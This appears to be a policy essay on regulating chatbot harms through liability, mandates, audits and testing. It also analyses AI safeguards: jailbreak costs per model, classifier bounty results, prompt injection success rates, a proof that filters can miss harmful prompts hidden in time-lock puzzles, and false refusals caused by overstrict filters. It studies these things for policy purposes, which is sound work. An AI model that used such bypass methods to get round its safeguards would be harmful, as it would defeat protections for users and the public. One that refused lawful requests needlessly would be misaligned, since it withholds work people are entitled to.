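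If checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500, a state that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under a negligence rule, which makes the owner pay if a fire results from a lack of reasonable care, a court checks only after a fire. The threat of paying $100,000 is enough to make owners install sprinklers, so only 1 percent of restaurants have fires. Checking that 1 percent costs the state an average of $5 across all restaurants. Shavell shows that the negligence rule stays cheaper even if inspectors visit only some restaurants at random.

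The advantage is smaller for AI outputs, for two reasons. First, there are far fewer very popular chatbots than restaurants, and one test covers everybody who uses the same model. A $1 million test of a chatbot with 100 million users costs a cent per user. Second, some of the harms are common. Having a court examine each of Grok's sexualised images would cost far more than having an inspector test the image generator once.

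### How the factors apply to different harms

Applied to particular harms, the four factors do not favour one tool throughout.

| Harm | Main considerations | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude of a stranger | Easy to recognise, very common, and victims rarely sue | Regulation |
| Bad tax advice | Hard to list in advance, and the loss is usually small enough for the company to pay | Liability |
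| Encouragement of a suicidal child | The company has the chat logs and families do sue, but the cause is hard to prove | Both |
| Help with a biological weapon | The harm could exceed any company's assets | Regulation, before release |

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and under liability alone, companies that may escape suit or be unable to pay take too little care. In his 2012 paper, he added that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from a negligence suit, because a court can examine more of its conduct than an inspector can. On this view, a company whose image generator meets every EU requirement could still owe damages to someone the generator harms.

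### Lawsuits by the states

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to deceive their customers. They accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, identifies as the core allegation. In their complaints, they cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and safeguards that users can easily get around. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. To win on deception, the states need to show only that OpenAI misled the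 public about what its product does, not that any particular answer was illegal.

Other states have used different legal theories. Florida's June lawsuit added claims of product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. In November, California accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health.

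Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that OpenAI responded by saying its teenage version already has safeguards against self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. A low average is compatible with a small number of very heavy users, whose cases are the ones that have reached court.

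Lawsuits by states make it harder for those who cause harm to escape suit, because an attorney general can act for people who would never hire a lawyer. They can also lead to large settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young people, and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

Supporters of mandates can reply that lawsuits make rules slowly and unevenly. Ten state courts may now reach ten different conclusions about the same chatbot. A deception claim depends on what the company promised, so a company that never called its chatbot safe would be harder to hold liable. A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, and OpenAI says it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company."

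The states suing OpenAI also want some of what a mandate would provide. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they are seeking civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. If they win, a judge will set safety requirements for a chatbot. Some of their demands go beyond outputs and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

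### Audited risk assessments in California

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, mostly regulates how a company manages risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

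Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess whether the chatbot could cause them physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy or unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe what it has done to reduce those risks and publish a child safety policy. Independent auditors then check its compliance.

A company may want its chatbot to greet children by name and ask about their day. In New York, it has to work out whether an unprompted personal question counts as a forbidden feature. In California, it has to assess whether the greeting could make a child dependent on the chatbot, and explain what it has done about that. This assessment can also cover features invented after the legislature voted.

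The drawback is that the company writes the assessment and can leave out an important risk, as X did with Grok. An auditor might have noticed, but one who depends on the company for repeat business may be reluctant to criticise it. An audit can also confirm that a company followed its procedures without showing that children are safer. No results are available yet.

California's requirements go beyond procedure. Persistent memory must be off by default for children. If the operator determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This last duty comes close to an output mandate, but it requires a particular response instead of forbidding one.

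The law also requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A separate California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at account setup and send apps the user's age group (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). Chatbots used through a web browser may not receive this signal, so their operators will need another method. An operator that keeps children out avoids most of the other duties, which may lead some companies to exclude teenagers instead of making their chatbots safer.

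### Testing before release

Anthropic proposed a federal testing regime on 10 June 2026. The company would have Congress regulate only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, Quartz reports. These developers would have to:

- test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up AI development;
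- publish summaries of the results;
- have at least one qualified independent evaluator review them;
- protect the model's weights and the computers that train it.

The government could block or delay a model that posed catastrophic risks. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which must meet safety rules because they can kill many people.

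Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It already tests its models for such dangers, so the rules might cost it less than they would cost some rivals, and approval requirements can keep new competitors out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) notes that Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public later that year, when a reputation for safety could be worth money. But the proposal exempts small companies and would let the government block Anthropic's own products.

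Three proposals before Congress take a similar approach. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
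| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act combines regulation with liability, much as Shavell recommended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Testing suits catastrophic risks because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. But it would not replace the mandates in New York or the EU. Amodei wants protections against political favouritism and would allow models to be blocked only for the four dangers, so an image generator that made fake nudes of strangers could pass every test. If Congress added fake nudes or advice on suicide to the list, developers would need output constraints to pass, and the testing law would become an output mandate,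 as China's system already is.

Blocking a model's release also raises its own free-speech problem. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech before it happens. If they treat a model's outputs as speech, a company could argue that a ban on release is worse than a fine for a particular answer. The government could more easily defend blocking a model that can help build a weapon than one that flatters teenagers.

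### Age flags, parental controls and published rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, would leave most decisions about children's use of chatbots to parents. It published its recommendations, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, in August 2026, when American states had nearly 100 chatbot bills. ITIF opposes content restrictions, age checks for all users and bans on chatbots for minors.

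ITIF's main proposal is a "child flag" that a parent would turn on once in the settings of a child's phone or computer. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is a minor. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if the flag is on. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would not have to collect identity documents. Parents could also set time limits, filter content and reduce flattery. ITIF argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another, and that parents can judge this better than legislators.

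Like Barthold, ITIF opposes a general "duty of care", which it expects would lead companies to block useful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. A rural teenager with no therapist nearby could lose one of their few sources of help.

Supporters of mandates can answer that parental controls protect only children whose parents use them, and that even those children can borrow a phone that has no flag. The controls also can't protect a woman whose neighbour uploads her photograph.

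ITIF supports some limits on outputs, including laws that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services. It also suggests tighter restrictions on discussing suicide for general-purpose chatbots that cannot do so safely than for chatbots that meet a clinical standard. Its disagreement with New York is therefore partly about which outputs a law should cover and how precisely the law should define them.

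Ball proposes that large developers publish the rules they give their models. A company with at least 25 million monthly users, some of whom may be minors, would have to disclose the limits that users cannot override, its measures to protect minors, and the reasons for each important change. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have relaxed its guidelines on suicide, but it would have had to explain why publicly. The proposal relies on public criticism and the risk of being sued to make a company hesitate before making such a change.

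The draft would also bar states for three years from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, including duties about mental health. States could still regulate the companies that offer chatbots to the public, but the two roles are hard to separate when one company both develops the AI and offers the chatbot.

### Punishing an output, a process or a harm

Most of these alternatives would still punish companies, so much of the dispute is about what a company should be punished for. Anthropic proposes fines linked to revenue. Ball would let the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, seek civil penalties from a company that failed to publish its rules. The state attorneys general want penalties as well as damages.

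| Approach | What puts a company in the wrong | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| New York's S9051B | Offering a forbidden feature to a user it has not established is an adult | Output |
| EU ban, for general-purpose image generators | Foreseeable forbidden images and inadequate safeguards | Output and process |
| California's SB 1119 | Failing to assess risks, submit to audits or set protective defaults | Mostly process |
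| Anthropic's proposal | Failing to test, disclose results or protect the model | Process |
| States' suits against OpenAI | Misleading the public about safety | Public claims |
| Negligence suit | Injuring someone through a lack of reasonable care | Harm |

Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old how to hide an eating disorder from her parents. The company violates a law against that output as soon as the chatbot answers, even if the girl ignores the advice. It violates a process rule only if it neglected the required assessments or safeguards. To win a negligence suit, her family would usually have to prove that she was harmed and that the company's carelessness caused the harm.

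Each approach gets some cases wrong. A rule that penalizes prohibited outputs can punish a careful company for a single filter failure. If the rule instead looks only at a company's safety process, it can excuse one that documents its safeguards well but releases an unsafe chatbot. Under negligence law, a reckless company owes no damages if its conduct happens to cause no harm. The EU's test for general-purpose providers reduces the first two errors by considering both outputs and process, but regulators then have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

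## Whether the safeguards can be made to work

xAI's case against Minnesota is partly a claim about engineering. A company can do everything right, and its model may still produce a forbidden image. If so, a law that punishes every such image demands the impossible.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different harmful requests, for every leading AI system it had tested. Breaking one system took ten minutes, while breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. A law cannot sensibly require a model that nobody can break, but it can require safeguards that make a model take hours to break instead of minutes.

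### Refusal training

Refusal training changes what a model tends to do but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so the model may still answer a harmful request that differs from those it was trained to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that it has been persistently difficult to change a model's knowledge deeply with methods applied after its main training.

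Even so, the training has improved. OpenAI tested two models on jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of them, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5 percent. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, before any classifier could stop the rest. OpenAI chose the test set, so attackers with new methods may do better.

Progress is not steady, however. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its earlier models had, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It largely fixed these problems by changing the standing instructions it gives the models on its own website. A company that uses the models with its own instructions would not automatically get that fix. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable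 answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models did.

More capable models are not reliably safer either. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a company's newest model is its safest, so it makes sense that China requires companies to repeat their safety assessment after an important update.

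### Classifiers

Classifiers have the best published results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes a successor to the system they presented in 2025. The new system checks each exchange in two stages.

The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that takes numbers from inside the model as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. The total indicates whether the exchange is becoming harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. The system averages the result over neighbouring pieces of text so that one suspicious word does not trigger a refusal.

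If the probe's score is high, a separate language model reads the question and answer together and gives its own score. The system then averages the two, weighting the probe's score at 55 percent and the model's at 45 percent, and refuses if the result is too high. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of all requests to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05 percent of all requests for refusal.

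Anthropic tested the safeguards by offering bounties to people who could break them. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

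| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

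Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No method worked on all eight questions. The system needs only 3.5 percent of the computing power used by the oldest system in the table, so running costs are a weak excuse for not having such a classifier.

Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, whereas they would have found about four at the oldest system's rate. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small enough that luck could explain part of the difference, and the systems guarded different models. The bounty programme also missed universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, which outside experts found using substantial effort and automated tools.

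### What it costs to break in

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has compared companies' safeguards under identical conditions. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

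| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These figures measure how hard the search is with FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker would find more jailbreaks. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, objected that the results do not fully assess the model's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

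Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for the method to explain. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack and that other developers already defend against each class. If so, a regulator can apply the EU's adequacy test, which refers to the state of the art, by comparing a company's safeguards with those its competitors already use. The UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. This supports the case for mandates, because penalties can lead a company to put more into its safeguards but would not help if the obstacle were technical.

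However, both organisations' strongest results concern weapons and hacking, the dangers developers have worked hardest on. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, said that breaking safeguards took five hours of effort for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. Some of the gap exists because companies prioritise a few dangers, building extra classifiers for those and relying on refusal training for the rest. Biological weapons are also easier to guard against without blocking much useful work, since few people have an innocent reason to ask about them. A company that can stop its chatbot from helping with a pathogen may therefore still be unable to stop it from encouraging a suicidal teenager.

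### Repeated attempts and repairs

A safeguard that stops most attempts may still fail against a persistent attacker. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The finding comes from a discussion of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, such a safeguard would stop about 93 percent of single attempts, and a company could truthfully report that rate even though about half of these attackers would succeed within ten attempts.

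Companies that host their models can respond by watching for repeated attempts, closing accounts and repairing the weakness. For example, after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. The classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure applies only to the technique that Anthropic already knew about.

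In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but they object that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A law that required companies to accept such reports, and protected the people who make them, would probably improve safeguards at little cost. It would also help settle disputes about compliance, because a regulator could see when a company learned of a weakness and how long it took to act.

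### The theoretical limits of filters

Better engineering may never close the gap completely. Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to prove that no practical filter can guard every possible model. Their main theorem concerns filters that read the user's prompt, and it makes four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. If it did not, it would cost about as much as the model, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.
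- The filter's developer can try out prompts on the model, but the filter does not have full access to its internal workings.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a fixed amount of computing, with no shortcut.

Suppose a filter has a tenth of a second to check each prompt and the model has ten seconds to process it. If a harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that takes five seconds to solve, the model can solve it but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues prove that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a model and a source of harmful prompts that such a filter can't tell apart from the innocent ones, so it has to let both through or block both.

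Two further theorems cover slower and more powerful filters, but only for models that cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Another shows that a filter can also fail when it is allowed to rewrite prompts instead of just rejecting them.

Output filters have more information because they see the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can fail too, even if they run for longer than the model, but the result matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build where anyone can easily see that an output is harmful.

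The theorems show that unfilterable models can exist, but they don't show that any chatbot on sale is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, that cost its victims more than $60 million. The newest classifiers also fall partly outside the theorems, because Anthropic's probe reads the internal numbers of the model it guards. That fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety cannot come entirely from filters outside the model.

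Opponents of a duty of result can fairly cite this work if the law defines the forbidden output broadly, as a ban on "manipulation" would. It is a poor defence for a company whose product made a fake nude, because a filter could have examined the finished picture however well the user disguised the request. The theorems matter less under a duty of reasonable safeguards, because the company has to do only what is feasible.

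A legislature may also choose a duty of result knowing that no company can meet it perfectly. The penalty then puts a price on each failure, giving the company a reason to keep improving its filters. On that reasoning, the price should be close to the harm done, or higher if the state detects only some failures. Minnesota's maximum of $500,000 per image would make sense as a price only if the harm were very large or detection very rare.

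### The arithmetic of false refusals

A developer can make any filter stricter to catch more harmful requests, but it will then refuse more lawful ones. Harmful requests are rare, so even a small error rate on lawful requests produces many mistaken refusals.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of the lawful ones.

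| Requests | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lawful | 499,950 | 99,490,050 | 99,990,000 |

The filter lets 100 harmful requests through and refuses about 500,000 lawful ones, or some 50 for each harmful request it stops. About 98 percent of its refusals are mistakes. The general rule is:

**lawful refusals per harmful request stopped = (lawful share × false-refusal rate) ÷ (harmful share × catch rate)**

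The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, the same filter would refuse only one lawful request for every two harmful ones. A filter that works well on a website with many abusers can therefore refuse mostly lawful requests in a school.

Measured rates are lower than the 0.5 percent in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's 2025 system refused 0.38 percent of live requests and its 2026 system refused 0.05 percent. At those rates, the filter in the example would wrongly refuse 38 or 5 lawful requests for each harmful one it stopped, instead of 50. The true numbers would be somewhat lower, since the measured rates include correct refusals. But these classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon. A company that also had to screen for sexual images, self-harm and flattery would need several more filters, and each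 would add its own mistakes.

The last few harmful requests are the hardest to stop without refusing lawful ones. Suppose the company in the example could raise its catch rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, but only by doubling its false-refusal rate to 1 percent. It would stop 90 more harmful requests and refuse another 500,000 lawful ones, which is more than 5,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be worth it to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent an undeserved compliment. A duty of result with a large penalty pushes companies towards the stricter setting whatever the harm, unless the law also limits false refusals, as China's recommended test does.

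### Who bears the false refusals

A filter with a low average rate of false refusals can still place a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose that 1 percent of lawful requests touch on a sensitive subject, such as infectious disease, and that a filter wrongly refuses 5 percent of those and no others. Its overall false-refusal rate is only 0.05 percent, but a microbiologist who sends 40 such requests a day gets about two refusals daily. For the same reason, Anthropic's 0.05 percent, which covers all requests, is not directly comparable with China's limit of 5 percent, which applies to a bank of test questions that includes sensitive subjects.

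Developers can make safeguards far too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had decided that most of what the safeguards blocked was acceptable, and it was free to correct the mistake within weeks. Under a mandate with large fines, a company might hesitate to loosen a filter because a regulator could later use the change as evidence against it.

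False alarms can also lower the quality of answers without producing a refusal. When Fable's classifiers flag a request as risky, they may pass it to a weaker model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Counting refusals would miss this loss of quality. But passing requests to a weaker model also has a safety benefit. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker model, which was presumably less able to help with anything dangerous.

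Developers can reduce the trade-off by finding out more about the user or the task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers Fable to everyone and lets organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos. Anthropic restricts another model, Opus 5, by task. The model may look for security flaws in source code, which helps programmers fix their own software, but not in finished programs whose source code is unavailable, where attackers more often look.

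Some recent models have reduced both kinds of error. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. A better model can more often tell a nurse's question from a poisoner's, so the developer can reduce one error without increasing the other. But at any given level of technology, the developer still has to decide where to set the threshold for refusing requests.

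### Recognisable and context-dependent outputs

How well a mandate can work depends largely on whether the forbidden output is recognisable without knowing anything else.

| Forbidden output | What a filter needs to know | Can it tell from the exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Whether the output sexualises a child | Usually, though some people's ages are unclear |
| Fake nude of a real adult | Whether the person is real and has consented | It can see nudity and an uploaded photograph, but not consent |
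| Help with a biological weapon | Whether the details would help, and who is asking | Often, but legitimate researchers ask similar questions |
| Dangerous medical advice | The user's age, illnesses and medicines | Only if the user has mentioned them |
| Flattery | Whether the praise is deserved | Only by judging the user's work |

Child sexual abuse material is the easiest case for a strict rule. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to ask a chatbot for it, so a company can set its filter very strictly and inconvenience few people. The filter will still make some mistakes, for instance with medical pictures or adults who look young, but these do little harm compared with the material it blocks.

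**Fake nudes of adults** are harder to block because a picture does not show whether the person in it agreed. A company can ask for proof of consent or refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. Refusing everyone is simpler but blocks some lawful pictures. Minnesota's ban, which has no exception for consent, is therefore easier for a filter to apply than the EU's, although it restricts more speech. Both rules seem feasible with current technology. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the EU ban, told Tech Policy Press that most AI providers "already have measures in place" against such images. Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to the same article.

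Safe medical advice depends on the patient. The usual dose of a painkiller is fine for most adults but may be dangerous for someone with liver disease. A filter that blocks every mention of a dose would refuse thousands of harmless questions, while one that allows them would fail to protect people who don't mention an illness. A model can do better than either filter by asking about other conditions before it answers. A law requiring models to ask would suit the technology better than one forbidding wrong answers.

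Flattery, which New York forbids for minors, comes close to the situation that Ball and colleagues describe. "This is a brilliant essay" may be flattery or a fair assessment, and a filter can distinguish the two only by judging the essay as well as the chatbot does. Developers have to reduce flattery mainly through training. A regulator could set a pass mark and test the result, for example by submitting 1,000 weak essays and counting how many the chatbot calls excellent. Treating each undeserved compliment as a violation would make little sense.

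**Conversations about suicide** fall between these cases. A request for help to plan a death is usually recognisable, but a child may reveal the danger gradually over many messages. Models seem to be getting better at this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was safer than its predecessor in serious situations where the danger emerges from the wider conversation rather than an explicit request, and that it applied limits for users under 18 more consistently. But these are the developer's own general findings, and Anthropic's trouble with Fable 5 on the same subject shows that the gains are not secure. New York's law would be more technically workable if enforcement concentrated on clear cases, such as a chatbot that helps a child write a suicide note.

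### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards are much weaker on open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove them. Davies estimated that such models are about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones.

The most promising remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their filter first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two such words, about 8 percent of the total, then went to a small classifier that decided which to remove. A stricter version removed them all. The two-step filter needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

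The researchers tested the models with harmless biology questions that indicate knowledge relevant to weapons. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did as well as the ordinary models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of relevant material. The filtered models largely withstood this training, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps.

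The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle is finding good training material. Experts spent more than $200,000 on the harmless dataset and tests that the researchers used, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

The method has other limits:

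- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. An additional safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplied information with further training.
- Filtering works for knowledge but apparently not for tendencies. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data did not reliably get models that resist producing it.
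- The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and no training as chatbots. The experiment does not show how well the method would work on a large commercial model.

These limits affect the laws described earlier. Removing facts would not stop a model from flattering a child or encouraging secrecy, because neither requires the specialised knowledge that helping with a pathogen does. Removing nudity from an image generator's training data may help at first, but that ability would be much easier to restore than knowledge of pathogens, because pictures of nudity are far easier to find than expert material.

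Strong safeguards on hosted models can still give governments time to prepare. When the UK AI Security Institute published its report, open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a new hosted model can give dangerous help and its safeguards hold, governments have roughly that long before a model that anyone can alter has the same ability. That time has already passed for fake nudes, because people can download image generators that make them. A mandate can still keep that ability out of popular apps, which take no technical skill to use. How far the law can reach people who alter downloaded models depends on enforcement.

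### AlgorithmWatch on liability for jailbreaks

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, proposed a way to divide responsibility while the EU was still negotiating its ban on sexual deepfakes. Its April 2026 policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), strongly supported the ban and called such images a form of gender-based violence that drives women out of public life. But it also said that it is "virtually impossible to guarantee with absolute certainty" that nobody can get around a safeguard.

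They concluded that only providers and deployers without adequate safeguards should be liable. The law should not ban a system that users can break only "with considerable effort", even though a successful jailbreak may seriously harm its victims. In return, companies would have to test their safeguards regularly, strengthen them when necessary and let users report weaknesses. They would also have to obtain consent from the people depicted, except in art and satire.

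If someone builds an app on another company's model and removes the model's safeguards, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would hold that person liable, not the original developer. The ban would apply to the new app. They worried that a broader rule would discourage even developers who had taken reasonable precautions from releasing open-source AI.

AlgorithmWatch does not sell a chatbot, so its view that perfect safeguards are unattainable carries more weight than the same view from xAI. The ban that the EU adopted also applies a test of adequate safeguards to general-purpose systems, but AlgorithmWatch remained critical of the legislation as a whole. In a later joint analysis with other rights groups, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, it called the harms "real and severe" but warned that a headline ban should not distract from the safeguards that the same package of amendments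 delayed or weakened.

Like Dean Ball's draft federal law, the proposal could leave some victims with nobody worth suing. The argument for accepting this is that the developer could have prevented the harm only by not releasing the model. This argument is stronger for a model with many valuable uses than for one that people download mainly to make sexual images.

"Considerable effort" also needs a definition, and the tests by FAR.AI and the UK institute suggest how to write one. A regulator could ask how many hours an expert needs to defeat the safeguard, or how much an attacker has to spend, and compare the answer with results for similar products. The transparent-clothing trick in the earlier hypothetical case took no expertise and only a few seconds, so the company would fail AlgorithmWatch's test and could not blame the limits of the technology.

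## Whether regulators can detect violations and make penalties count

To punish a company for weak safeguards, a regulator has to measure the weakness, work out how many violations it amounts to, and collect the penalty. Collection has gone badly in the United Kingdom, where the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act. That law requires online services to protect users from illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, reports that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines totalled £135,000, less than 2 percent of the amount imposed.

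### What a test score shows

Chance can affect whether a model meets a pass mark, even though this looks like the easiest kind of mandate to enforce because the result is a number. In China's recommended test, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 risky questions, so it may answer no more than 15. Those 300 questions are only a sample of what users might ask, so the result depends partly on which ones are chosen.

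Suppose a model refuses a share *p* of all such questions, and each test question is an independent random draw. The chance that it answers 15 or fewer of the 300 is:

**chance of passing = sum, for k from 0 to 15, of C(300, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(300 − k)**

Here *k* is the number of questions the model answers, and C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 300.

| Share of risky questions the model really refuses | Chance of passing |
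|---|---|
| 97% | 98% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

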